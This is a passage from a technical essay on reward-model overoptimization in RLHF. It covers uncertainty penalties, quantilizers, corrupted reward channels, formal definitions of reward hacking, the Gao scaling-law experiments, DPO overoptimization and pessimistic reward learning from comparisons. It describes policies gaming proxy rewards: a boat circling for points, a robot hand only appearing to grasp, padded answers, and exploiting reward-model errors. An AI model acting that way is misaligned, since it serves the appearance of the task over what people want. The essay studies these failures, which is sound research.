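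Pessimism seems suited to extremal failures, since the errors lie far from the data, but whether the penalty catches them depends on what the reward model can represent. In the length example, suppose people rate 10,000 answers, spread evenly between 50 and 150 tokens, and each rating has a standard deviation of 1. A straight-line model's prediction at 800 tokens then has a standard error of about 0.24. Subtracting two standard errors leaves a score of 5.6, so the pessimistic policy still writes the longest answer it can, although the true reward at 800 tokens is zero. More ratings make this worse, because the penalty shrinks while the error stays at 6.1.

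If the model can also fit a curve, the same ratings give a standard error of about 6.6 at 800 tokens, because curvature is hard to estimate from such a narrow range. A penalty of two standard errors then typically leads to answers of around 200 tokens, with a gold reward of about 1.5 out of a possible 2. The two cases differ in realizability, because the penalty measures uncertainty only among functions the model can represent, and a straight-line model cannot represent the true one.

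Whether pessimism can address a causal failure also depends on the reward model's features. If none of the labeled answers were padded, a reward model whose features distinguish padding from information should be uncertain about a padded answer, because such an answer is unlike the data. But a model that represents only length will treat it as an ordinary long answer.

### Errors that the data teach

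A penalty for uncertainty cannot correct a mistake that labelers make consistently. Suppose that labelers compare a confident wrong answer with a hedged correct one 1,000 times and prefer the confident one 70% of the time. The Bradley–Terry formula puts the confident answer ahead by 0.85 points, with a standard error of about 0.07. After a penalty of two standard errors, the wrong answer still leads by 0.7 points, and more labels of the same kind would increase that lead by shrinking the penalty.

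Jin and colleagues' theorem assumes that the recorded rewards come from the same process that will reward the learned policy. When those rewards come from human labelers, the theorem guarantees good performance only by the labelers' standard, which is not the same as what people want. Gao and colleagues mention a robot hand, trained from human feedback, that learned only to appear to grasp a ball.

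A policy that searches for reward-model errors cannot exploit them if the uncertainty quantifier is valid, but practical penalties leave errors to exploit wherever they underestimate the uncertainty. This is true whether or not the policy intends to deceive. A labeler who plants false preferences defeats even a valid penalty, because the planted data lower the reward model's estimated uncertainty.

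### Quantilizers and corrupted rewards

Some AI safety researchers had already proposed limiting optimization instead of correcting the reward. In a 2016 workshop paper, Jessica Taylor of MIRI introduced the quantilizer, an agent that chooses at random from the best-scoring fraction q of a base distribution of actions. For a language model, the base distribution could be the reference policy, and a quantilizer with q = 0.1 would pick at random from the top-scoring tenth of that policy's responses.

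MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the work, gives the main result that a 0.1-quantilizer has an expected cost of at most 10 times that of the base distribution, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times. A q-quantilizer makes no action more than 1/q times as probable as the base distribution does, so it can raise the average of any nonnegative cost by at most that factor. If one in 10,000 of the reference policy's responses is harmful in a way that the reward model misses, at most one in 1,000 of the 0.1-quantilizer's responses will be.

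The factor 1/q is also the coverage coefficient C from the previous section, with the reference policy's responses as the data. As shown earlier, a limit on KL divergence does not give the same worst-case protection, but best-of-n sampling does, because it makes no response more than n times as probable. Best-of-10 and the 0.1-quantilizer therefore have the same worst-case factor, but the quantilizer's responses have an average rank of 0.95, compared with 0.91 for best-of-10. This is consistent with Taylor's proof that quantilization is optimal among strategies with the same cost limit.

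Quantilizers need a weaker condition than pessimism. If a reward model's average absolute error on the reference policy's responses is ε, its average error on a quantilizer's responses is at most ε/q, regardless of which responses have the errors. A developer can estimate ε by having people judge a random sample of the reference policy's responses, but nobody can check an uncertainty quantifier on every possible response. The ε/q bound is loose, however. If ε is 0.1 points, it allows an average error of 1 point when q = 0.1 and 10 points when q = 0.01.

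MIRI also reports that quantilizers depend strongly on the base distribution and behave poorly in repeated games. The bound weakens over successive choices. Ten choices with q = 0.1 can make a particular sequence up to 10¹⁰ times as probable as it is under the base distribution, so a language model should quantilize over whole responses rather than single tokens.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna et al., 2017) studies agents whose observed reward differs from the true reward in some states. One example is a boat-racing program that circled in a lagoon, hitting the same targets for points and losing every race. The paper first proves that no agent can do well without assumptions about the corruption. For every environment, there is another in which good and bad states are swapped and the corruption makes the observations identical, so an agent that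 does well in one does badly in the other.

They then assumed that at most q states are corrupt (q is now a number of states) and that high-reward states are common. Agents that maximize observed reward still have nearly the worst possible loss, as do agents that treat it only as evidence about true reward. A quantilizing agent, which picks a random state among those with high observed reward, does much better. With 1,000 states, one corrupt, the best threshold for observed reward is about 0.97 on a scale from 0 to 1. At least 32 states lie above it, so the agent picks the corrupt one at most about 3% of the time, and its average loss is at most about 0.06.

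Everitt and colleagues tested randomization on a grid of 25 tiles, including one corrupt tile whose observed reward was 1 and true reward was 0. When four other tiles had a true reward of 0.9, Q-learning averaged a true reward of 0.009 after a million steps, while a quantilizing agent averaged 0.77. With one good tile, the same quantilizing agent averaged 0.05 and a less selective one averaged 0.38. Randomization works better when there are more good options for each corrupt one.

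Pessimism would not have helped in this experiment. Q-learning spent almost all its time on the corrupt tile, so a penalty based on visit counts would have been close to zero there. Everitt and colleagues also considered assuming that the true reward lies within a fixed distance ε of the observed one. They rejected this because corrupt states in their examples combine a high observed reward with little or no true reward. An uncertainty quantifier lets the distance vary between actions, but the distance must then be large for exactly the corrupt ones.

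More data helps if it comes from a different source. Suppose at most q states give corrupt observations. Everitt and colleagues proved that an agent can then learn the true reward if it can observe each state's reward either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2q different states, since most of those observations must be correct. Human judgments of a policy's answers can provide a similar check on a reward model if the judges don't share its errors.

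### When does optimizing a proxy go wrong?

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyzes a proxy that omits something people value. In its example, a content feed has four attributes (advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being), and its value is their sum. Because attention is limited, the squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement. Suppose the feed starts at 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a value of 16, and no attribute can fall below zero. Optimizing the proxy may first raise the value to as much as 20, with every attribute at 5, but it ends with the attributes at about 7.1, 7.1, 0 and 0, for a value of 14.1.

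Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that optimizing any such incomplete proxy eventually makes people arbitrarily worse off if the omitted attributes can fall far enough and the feasible states above any given level of value form a bounded set. A penalty for moving far from the data would stop the feed somewhere along the path, but one cannot tell where the total peaks from a reward model that contains only two attributes. They instead recommend limiting the agent's impact or letting people revise the proxy periodically.

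*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) studies when a proxy is completely safe to optimize. A proxy and a true reward are hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise the average proxy reward while lowering the average true reward. In the paper's example, a person values three clean rooms equally. Rewarding a robot for cleaning two of them is unhackable, but rewarding it for the attic alone is hackable, because the robot gets more proxy reward for cleaning the attic than for cleaning both other rooms.

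The robot in this example either cleans a room or does not, without randomizing. Skalse and colleagues proved that over the set of all policies, including those that randomize, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if one of them is constant or both rank every policy identically. Even a reward model that ranks all responses correctly can fail this condition. Suppose three responses have gold rewards of 0, 1.2 and 2 and proxy rewards of 0, 1 and 3. A policy that always gives the middle response earns 1.2 in gold reward and 1 in proxy reward. A policy that gives the worst or the best response with equal probability earns 1.0 in gold reward and 1.5 in proxy reward, so the two rewards rank these policies in opposite order.

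No realistic reward model meets this standard, and Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that it is conservative. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a less strict definition from Laidlaw and colleagues (2024). Under this definition, a proxy that correlates with the true reward under the reference policy is hackable only if the policy that maximizes it earns less true reward than the reference policy. The pessimistic guarantee nearly excludes this outcome, because with a valid penalty the learned policy earns at least the reference policy's average true reward minus twice the average penalty on the reference policy's responses.

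In tasks with many steps, small errors in the proxy reward can lead to bad outcomes. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) studies an agent that must pass through an intermediate state to reach its goal, and then spends a long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. Suppose reaching the goal gives a reward of 100 and each round takes 50 steps, for an average of 2 per step. If the proxy mistakenly assigns a reward of 5 to the intermediate state, the agent earns the most proxy reward by staying there forever. The error is only 5% of the largest reward, but it exceeds the best achievable average reward per step.

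The early-stopping rule in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski et al., 2023) comes closest to pessimism. The paper treats the proxy and the true reward as directions in the space of policies' behavior and measures the proxy's error as the angle between them. If that angle is at most θ, any policy change that makes an angle of less than 90° − θ with the proxy also raises the true reward. The rule stops training when no such change remains. Like pessimism, it improves the policy under every reward that the developer considers possible. In the paper's experiments, it always prevented overoptimization but gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of environment. The rule requires a value for θ, just as pessimism requires a valid penalty.

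Safety researchers reached these ideas largely without drawing on offline reinforcement learning. Everitt and colleagues cite no work on it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, Skalse and colleagues, and Gao and colleagues do not mention it in their related-work discussions, although the Skalse and Gao papers appeared more than a year after Jin and colleagues published their theorem. Gao and colleagues do cite Taylor and Everitt for ways to reduce overoptimization.

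## What did the overoptimization scaling studies measure?

In 2022 Gao and colleagues measured how far a policy can move from its reference policy before further optimization against the reward model lowers the gold reward. They found that gold reward rises and then falls along simple curves. Many later studies of overoptimization have reused their design.

### A large reward model in place of people

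Fitting a curve takes more measurements than human judges can practically provide, so Gao and colleagues used the score of a 6-billion-parameter reward model that OpenAI had trained for InstructGPT as their gold reward. The policy, a GPT-3 model fine-tuned on human demonstrations, generated pairs of responses to the same instruction, and the researchers always labeled the response with the higher gold score as preferred. They held back a tenth of the resulting 100,000 comparisons for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

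They then optimized against each proxy with best-of-n sampling and with PPO, and scored the resulting responses with the gold model. Because the gold model can score any response, they could track the gold reward throughout optimization. They shifted each scale so that the starting policy's average score was zero, and scaled the gold scores to have a standard deviation of 1. In most PPO runs they set the KL penalty to zero, so only PPO's own limit on the size of each update constrained the policy.

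### Two curves and their peaks

The horizontal axis of the study is d = √KL, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. For small changes, KL divergence grows as the square of the change, so its square root behaves like a distance. Gao and colleagues found that the average gold reward R follows

R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling

R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

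The coefficients α and β are fitted to the data, and this β is not the KL penalty coefficient. Roughly, α is how quickly gold reward improves at first, and β is how quickly that improvement diminishes.

Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/2β, where the gold reward is α²/4β. (A chart caption in the paper mislabels α/2β, the distance at the peak, as the maximum score.) For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β, so the peak is at log d = α/β − 1, where the gold reward is βd.

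| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Distance d at the peak | α/2β | exp(α/β − 1) |
| Gold reward at the peak | α²/4β | β · exp(α/β − 1) |
| Distance at which the whole gain is lost | α/β | exp(α/β) |
| Share of the peak gain at half the peak distance | 75% | 85% |
| Share of the peak gain at twice the peak distance | 0% | 61% |

The last two rows show that, under either formula, stopping at half the distance to the peak loses less than going to twice that distance. A developer who does not know where the peak lies therefore has reason to be cautious.

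With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold reward from best-of-n sampling peaks at d = 2.5, a KL divergence of 6.25 nats. That takes about 1,400 samples and gains 1.25 standard deviations. The gain is still 1.16 at 60,000 samples and would not fall to zero until about 200 billion. Best-of-n therefore overoptimizes slowly in practice, because KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of n.

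The best-of-n formula has stronger support than the reinforcement learning formula. Gao and colleagues proposed the best-of-n formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, about 6 nats. They then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats, and the formula predicted the new results well. The version published in 2023 states that they chose the reinforcement learning formula after seeing all the data. They tested only whether coefficients fitted to the early part of a run predicted the rest. That formula also has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it probably fails close to the starting policy. Replacing log d with log(1 + d) removes the infinite slope but makes the formula extrapolate substantially worse.

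The scaling studies could not find a satisfactory formula for the proxy score, which grew roughly in proportion to d but exceeded their extrapolations at large d. Such a formula might have helped developers, who see only the proxy score, to infer the gold reward.

### What moves the peak

Larger reward models withstood more optimization. With the policy fixed at 1.2 billion parameters and the data at 90,000 comparisons, the coefficients changed smoothly with the logarithm of the reward model's size. For reinforcement learning, α hardly changed and β fell as the reward model grew. If α stays at 1 and β falls from 0.5 to 0.4, the peak moves from d = 2.7 to d = 4.5 and its height rises from 1.4 to 1.8.

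More data helped too, though α and β varied less regularly with it. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size predicted the gold model's choices barely better than chance. Training repeatedly on the same comparisons helped much less than adding new ones. Random guessing gives a test loss of 0.693. One pass over 2,000 comparisons gave 0.686, four passes over the same comparisons gave 0.684, and one pass over 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655.

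Gao and colleagues suspected that two reward models with the same test loss would be equally robust to optimization, regardless of their size and amount of training data, and found weak evidence for it. If the pattern held generally, a developer could use a reward model's test loss to judge how hard to optimize against it.

Policy size mattered less than expected in "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization". A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less gold reward than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started out better, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was almost the same. The paper compared only these two sizes, so the result is weak evidence about much larger policies.

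KL divergence was a poor measure for comparing methods. Reinforcement learning needed far more of it than best-of-n sampling, both to improve the gold reward and to overoptimize. A policy can change in ways that increase KL divergence without affecting either reward, while a small, well-aimed change can exploit the reward model while adding little KL divergence. The two methods looked much more alike when gold reward was plotted against proxy reward, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak. A KL limit that is safe for one method is therefore a poor guide to what is safe for another.

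### A KL penalty worked like early stopping

The KL penalty is the standard restraint in RLHF, but in this experiment it did not raise the gold reward reached at a given KL divergence. Gao and colleagues trained policies with penalties of different strengths and plotted gold reward against KL divergence, and the curves coincided. A stronger penalty made the policy settle sooner, at a smaller divergence. A developer could have reached the same gold reward by training without a penalty and stopping early.

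The penalty did raise the proxy reward at a given KL divergence, so the gap between proxy and gold reward was wider with the penalty than without it. One reader of the online summary by Gao and colleagues pointed out that training with and without the penalty must then produce different policies that happen to receive the same gold reward. Leo Gao guessed that penalized runs take many more steps to reach the same KL divergence and that something odd happens during the extra steps. He also said he was less confident in this result than in the others, because he had seen it depend on the training settings.

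The finding sets a standard for the defenses in later sections. An uncertainty penalty that only slows the policy down will raise the gold reward at the end of a long run, but so would stopping early. To do better than early stopping, a defense has to raise the gold reward at a given distance or at the peak. However, early stopping requires some knowledge of where the peak is, which a developer without a gold reward lacks.

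### Reading α and β as Goodhart effects

Gao and colleagues used Manheim and Garrabrant's classification to interpret the coefficients. Regressional Goodhart, in which selection picks up noise along with quality, makes gold reward rise more slowly than proxy reward but never makes it fall. The proxy score rises roughly in proportion to d, so they measured regressional Goodhart as the proxy's slope minus α. If the proxy gained 2 points per unit of distance and α were 1, half of the proxy's gain would be noise, as in the equal-variance example of the previous section.

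"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" attributes the β term, which eventually pulls gold reward down, mainly to extremal Goodhart, the failure of the proxy outside its training data. On this reading, β falls with proxy size because larger reward models extrapolate better. Causal Goodhart would look like regressional Goodhart in these experiments. The reading also suggests that a pessimism penalty could reduce β if the reward model's uncertainty grows as responses move away from the data. The penalty would do little about α because it cannot remove uniform noise.

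The evidence that Goodhart effects separate so neatly is weak. A reader of the online summary doubted that they do, and Leo Gao agreed that the boundaries are "a bit blurry" beyond simple regressional noise. The published version keeps the interpretation of α but drops the one for β.

The shape of the curve cannot settle the matter either, because many kinds of error produce a rise followed by a fall. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, studied this for best-of-n sampling. Let g(u) be the average gold reward of responses at proxy rank u, where u runs from 0 for the lowest proxy score to 1 for the highest. With n samples, the expected gold reward changes with n at a rate of

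∫ g′(u) · uⁿ · |log u| du

Raising n moves the weight in this average toward the top ranks. If g rises and then falls, the rate can switch from positive to negative only once, so the gold reward has a single peak. Any error, such as a padding habit or a systematic mistake by labelers, can have this effect if it makes the top-scoring responses worse than those just below them.

Khalaf and colleagues claim to prove that any bounded gold reward must follow one of four patterns: steady improvement, a rise and then a fall, a fall and then a rise, or decline from the start. This claim is too strong. If g is 1 for ranks between 0.5 and 0.9 and for ranks above 0.999, and 0 elsewhere, the expected gold reward is about 0.40 for n = 1, 0.61 for n = 3, 0.05 for n = 45 and 0.99 for n = 5,000, so it has two turning points. The theorem does hold when g changes direction at most once.

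Optimizing an imperfect proxy need not lower the true reward. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant. Best-of-n sampling chooses the same outputs with this proxy as with the true reward.

Khalaf and colleagues also used the single peak to choose n. A developer scores a sample of responses with both the proxy and a better but more expensive judge, then solves for the n at which the rate above is zero. In a test where they made the proxy wrong only for its top 5% of responses, softening the selection in this way gave about 10% more gold reward than ordinary best-of-n from about 50 samples onward. The method needs gold scores only once, for calibration.

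### What repeated labeling should gain

The formulas also predict what happens when a developer collects fresh comparisons and retrains the reward model between rounds of optimization. Gao and colleagues made two assumptions: α and β stay the same in every round, and the distances covered in successive rounds add up. If the policy covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, each round contributes (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)). Adding up the k rounds gives

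R(d) = d(α − β log d + β log k)

Training in k rounds instead of one raises the gold reward by βd log k. With α = 1, β = 0.5 and d = 2.7, the gold reward is 1.36 after one round and 2.30 after two. The α term does not change, so under the Goodhart interpretation, new labels reduce extremal errors but not regressional ones.

The formula becomes implausible when extrapolated. Setting its slope to zero shows that the peak with k rounds is k times as far out and k times as high as with one, so ten rounds would bring ten times the gain. The benefit comes from restarting each round on the steep first part of the curve, where the formula probably fails. Gao and colleagues did not run the experiment, but they accept that the result can hold only up to some number of rounds and that the minimum useful distance per round is unknown.

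### Overoptimization without a separate reward model

The Gao study does not draw on offline reinforcement learning. The closest entry in its reference list is a 2022 paper by Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving on estimating the uncertainty of language reward models. When asked online whether ten small reward models would do better than one model ten times as large, Leo Gao guessed that a simple ensemble would do a lot worse.

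Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, made the connection to offline reinforcement learning while extending the measurements to a different way of training. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model. It starts from the earlier formula for the best KL-penalized policy, which is proportional to π₀ · exp(r/β), where β is again the strength of the penalty. Solving for the reward gives

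r(x, y) = β log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] + a constant for each prompt

The constant cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula, so a developer can substitute this expression for the reward and train the policy directly on the comparisons. The policy never generates new responses during training, and there is no separate reward model for it to exploit.

DPO also overoptimizes. Rafailov and colleagues trained open models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries, using DPO and two variants, IPO and SLiC, that replace its loss function. They ran each method at seven penalty strengths. GPT-4 judged how often the resulting summaries beat human-written ones on 256 held-out prompts. As the KL divergence increased, the win rate rose and then fell. Many runs did best after a quarter of one pass through the data and then got worse. The smallest model overoptimized almost at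 once, while the largest, when trained with IPO, showed little or no overoptimization.

The reinforcement learning formula fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. A quadratic in d, which is the form of the best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well. The experiment therefore confirms that win rates rise and then fall as d increases, and that d is a useful variable, but it cannot distinguish between the two formulas.

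Rafailov and colleagues also tested whether a model that predicts the labelers' choices more accurately makes a better policy. They found little or no correlation for DPO and SLiC, and a weak one for IPO that disappeared when they compared models of the same size. This counts against relying on test accuracy to decide how far to optimize, at least for methods that train the policy directly.

They trace the problem to missing data. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses and the dataset contains two comparisons, one preferring the first response to the second and one preferring the second to the first. DPO's loss is lowest when the policy makes the first two equally likely relative to the reference policy. If the reference policy gives them equal probability, a policy that splits its probability evenly between them minimizes the loss. So does a policy that gives each of them the same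 tiny probability and puts nearly everything on the third response. Which of the two policies training produces is therefore an accident of the procedure. A pessimistic learner would choose the first policy, because the dataset has no comparisons involving the third response.

An appendix describes the same weakness token by token. DPO's training can be viewed as estimating the value of each next token, which depends on everything the policy might write afterward, including continuations that appear nowhere in the data. With a weak KL penalty, the estimate comes close to the value of the best possible continuation, much as the greedy rule in the 101-action bandit chose the action with the luckiest estimate. Rafailov and colleagues identify this as the classical problem in offline reinforcement learning and cite Kumar and colleagues' conservative Q-learning, which offers a remedy, but they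 do not test any remedy themselves.

### How much optimization can the data support?

The 2022 formulas leave out the number of comparisons, except through the fitted values of α and β. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose an explicit rule. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, the best achievable gain grows like

√min(log M, K)

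Their argument starts from an idealized pool of possible responses whose gold rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. For each prompt, a random fraction p of the pool is relevant. They then bound the gain in two ways.

1. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. For any other response, the data provide no information, so its expected reward is just the average. The most that a policy can hope for is the best of the 2pM responses, and the expected maximum of that many normal draws exceeds the average by at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).
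2. A policy within K nats of a reference policy that ignores rewards can gain at most σ√(2K). Best-of-n sampling shows why. Its KL divergence is roughly log n, and the best of n normal draws exceeds the average by roughly σ√(2 log n).

The smaller bound applies. Aouad and colleagues also constructed a dataset that compares every pair among about √(2M) responses, and a policy that comes within a constant factor of the bound on that dataset. This upper bound holds for every way of using the data, so no pessimistic method could exceed it in this model.

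In practice, the KL budget should grow like log(pM). A smaller budget leaves information unused, and a larger one adds only the risk of overoptimization. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 adds log 500, or about 6.2 nats, to the budget, and each doubling of the data adds only 0.7. If one response in a hundred is relevant, those budgets are about 1.8 and 8.0 nats, up to constants that the theory leaves open. For best-of-n sampling, this means letting n grow in proportion to the number of relevant comparisons.

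A developer with little data should therefore be very cautious and relax that caution only slowly as data accumulates. The gain grows even more slowly, because doubling it requires quadrupling log(pM). If 1,000 relevant comparisons support a certain gain, twice that gain takes 1,000⁴, or a trillion. A KL penalty of fixed strength doesn't adjust to the amount of data. The new rule does so on average, but it still sets one budget for all responses, whereas a pessimistic penalty can be small for responses that resemble the data and large for the rest.

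Aouad and colleagues tested the rule at a larger scale than the 2022 study. They used a 70-billion-parameter reward model to supply the gold reward, and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. A 4-billion-parameter policy wrote 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, giving 300 comparisons per prompt and up to 300,000 in total. They varied the strength of selection on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each and recorded the highest average gold reward for each proxy.

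For the smallest proxy and error-free labels, a curve based on √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the peaks, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. The result held with a close approximation to ideal KL-penalized training in place of best-of-n, and with noise that flipped a third of the labels.

The evidence for slow growth is strong, but the exact form is less certain. A curve based on plain log M explained 99.0% in the same setting and fitted slightly better than √log M when the smallest proxy had noisy labels. For the two larger proxies, the tests favored √log M. The model behind the formula also assumes that a comparison gives no information about responses it did not include, whereas in the experiment every test prompt was new, so the whole gain came from the proxies' ability to generalize. The fit therefore supports the formula as a description of the growth, but not necessarily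 the model's explanation for it.

The model does not explain why gold reward falls. It assumes a proxy that exactly equals the expected gold reward given the data, and optimizing such a proxy harder makes gold reward plateau. The decline in earlier studies must therefore come from errors in the fitted reward model. The experimenters used the gold reward itself to locate each peak, and they selected or reweighted existing responses without training a policy. They list policy training and human preferences as future work.

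### What a simulated gold reward cannot show

The main weakness of the 2022 paper's design is that the gold model can give a worse answer a higher score. In one example, the prompt is a riddle asking what is full of holes but still holds water. With 10 samples, the proxy's top-scoring answer was a sponge, which is correct, and the gold model gave it 0.48. With 30,000 samples, the proxy's top-scoring answer was about potholes damaging passing vehicles, and the gold model gave it 0.55, so the study measured the extra optimization as an improvement.

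A simulated gold reward is correct by definition, so experiments that use one cannot detect labels that misrepresent what people want. Gao and colleagues think this mismatch plausibly accounts for most of the difficulty of specifying what an AI system should do. In the online discussion, Leo Gao distinguished three problems: the reward model may fail on new kinds of responses, it may fit its data badly, and the data may not reflect what people intend. The experiments measure the first two. As the previous section showed, a penalty for uncertainty does not address the third, so tests with simulated labels make pessimism look more effective than it is by leaving out errors it cannot fix.

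The simulation may also understate the errors it does include. Proxy and gold models often share an architecture and similar training, so they likely share some mistakes, which an experiment cannot count as errors. Gao and colleagues say that the method gives only a lower bound on overoptimization, and that the underestimate probably worsens as the proxy approaches the gold model in size. Their largest proxy was half the size of the gold model. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), which reuses the design, explains that experimenters make the gold model much larger than the proxy to imitate human preferences too complex for a finite network to capture.

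Simulated labels are also usually more consistent than human ones, which can hide overoptimization. *AlpacaFarm* (2023) compared three sources of labels for training a 7-billion-parameter model: paid crowdworkers, a varied group of simulated annotators with added random errors, and a single GPT-4 prompt. As optimization continued, win rates rose and then fell with the crowdworkers and the noisy simulation, but did not fall with the single GPT-4 prompt. An experimenter using only the GPT-4 labels would have concluded that best-of-1,024 sampling was much better than PPO, which the human results contradicted.

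The GPT-4 annotator agreed with the majority of human labelers more often than the noisy simulation did, so agreement was a poor guide to whether a simulation would reproduce overoptimization. The difference seems to be consistency. A single annotation differed from the majority of three further annotations by the same source 35% of the time for humans and 10% of the time for GPT-4. But the 2022 study found overoptimization with perfectly consistent labels, using proxies much smaller than the gold model. Noisy human labels might make gold reward peak earlier.

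Replacing the gold model with people is difficult because human judges are slow and find it easier to compare two responses than to score one, while plotting a curve requires a score at every stage of training. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) notes that nearly all earlier studies used simulated gold rewards for these reasons. For a more realistic test, it uses GPT-4o to compare responses from different stages of training and converts the win rates into Elo scores, as in chess. This removes the need for a gold score, but the judge is still a language model.

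## Does the guarantee hold when the reward is learned from human comparisons?

The guarantee holds in a changed form when the reward is learned from human comparisons. The uncertainty is now about the difference in reward between two responses instead of the reward of a single response, and the guarantee covers performance only relative to a reference that the learner chooses. The estimator in the proofs is also much harder to compute, and nobody can compute it exactly for a language model.

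### Comparisons measure differences

The uncertainty quantifier of Jin and colleagues bounds the error in a single response's reward. No amount of preference data can provide that bound, because the Bradley–Terry formula depends only on the difference between two responses' scores. Preference data can bound the error in a difference, but only between responses that a chain of comparisons connects. For example, if labelers compare A with B 1,000 times and C with D 1,000 times, every response appears in 1,000 comparisons, yet the data do not show whether A is better than C.

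If labelers also compare B with C four times, the comparisons connect A to D. For evenly matched responses, n comparisons estimate the gap with a standard error of about 2/√n points. This is 0.06 for A and B but 1.0 for B and C, so the estimated gap between A and D also has a standard error of about 1.0. The number of labels a response has is therefore a poor measure of its uncertainty.

Comparisons are also less informative when one response is much better than the other. The information in one comparison is p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the better response wins. This is 0.25 for equal scores and 0.0066 for a gap of five points, so estimating the larger gap with the same precision takes about 38 times as many comparisons.

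### A reward model that is accurate on average

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) gave the first analysis of pessimism for RLHF in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*. They assume the reward is θ·φ(x, y), where φ(x, y) is a known vector of d features and θ is an unknown weight vector of bounded norm. In a language model, the features would be the activations that feed the final layer, so the assumption amounts to training only the last layer of the reward model.

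Ordinary reward-model training, a method called maximum likelihood, gives an estimate θ̂ of these weights. Let z be the difference between the features of the two responses in a comparison, and let Σ be the average of zzᵀ over all n comparisons. Apart from a small regularization term, Zhu and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

(θ̂ − θ)ᵀ Σ (θ̂ − θ) ≤ constant · [d + log(1/δ)] / (γ²n)

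where γ is the smallest value of p(1 − p) that the limits on the reward allow. The left-hand side is the average squared error in the predicted gap over the pairs that labelers compared.

At the true weights, the gradient of the training loss comes only from labeling noise and has a size of about √(d/n). The loss curves upward at a rate of at least γ in the directions that the data cover, so the noise can move the estimate only about √(d/n)/γ from the true weights. The result also covers rankings of several responses, which InstructGPT's labelers produced. If each ranking is split into pairs, as OpenAI did, the estimate still converges but uses the data less efficiently than fitting the whole ranking.

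Accuracy on the compared pairs does not guarantee a good policy. Zhu and colleagues show this with four responses to one prompt, A, B, C and D. The reward depends on two features, with true weights of −1 and 0.1. A has both features, B has only the first, C has neither, and D has only the second, so their rewards are −0.9, −1, 0 and 0.1, and D is best. Labelers compare A with B every time except once, when they compare B with C.

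The many comparisons of A with B fix the second weight at about 0.1, but only the single comparison of B with C gives information about the first. With probability 27%, the labeler prefers B to C by chance. Maximum likelihood then raises the first weight as far as the limit on the weights allows, to about 1.36. A policy that maximizes the estimated reward picks A and earns −0.9 when it could have earned 0.1. Further comparisons of A with B don't help, because the labeler still prefers B to C 27% of the time. Zhu and colleagues proved that the expected shortfall never drops below 0.1, and with many comparisons of A with B it is about 0.27.

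This reward model misjudges the gap between B and C by 2.4 points, but with 10,000 comparisons of A with B, the usual measure, root-mean-square error over the compared pairs, is only about 0.02 points. A test set collected in the same way would not reveal the problem, because it would consist almost entirely of comparisons of A with B.

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang et al., 2024) gives a more general analysis. It proves that, for a given data distribution, a low enough average error guarantees a good policy. But for any fixed level of error, there are realistic data distributions on which the resulting policy can still be bad, even if it is penalized for moving away from the reference policy. For language models, the average error may need to be extremely low, because a response that makes up one-millionth of the data can be overrated by a full point while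 adding only one-millionth of a point to the average absolute error.

### Pessimism over a set of reward functions

The pessimistic estimator of Zhu and colleagues keeps every plausible set of weights instead of just the best one. Its confidence set contains all θ′ for which √[(θ′ − θ̂)ᵀ Σ (θ′ − θ̂)] is at most a radius f, which the convergence result supplies. For each policy, the learner finds the weights in this set that make the policy look worst relative to a reference feature vector v. In the linear case this minimum has a formula:

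worst-case value = θ̂·u − f · √(uᵀΣ⁻¹u)

Here u is the policy's average feature vector, over prompts, minus v. The learner then picks the policy with the highest worst-case value.

The table applies this rule to the example after the misleading comparison. C is the reference, and A and B have been compared 10,000 times. The penalty is two standard errors of the gap from C, calculated as if the responses in each comparison were evenly matched.

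| Response | True reward | Estimate | Penalty | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.9 | 1.46 | 4.0 | −2.5 |
| B | −1.0 | 1.36 | 4.0 | −2.6 |
| C (reference) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.06 |

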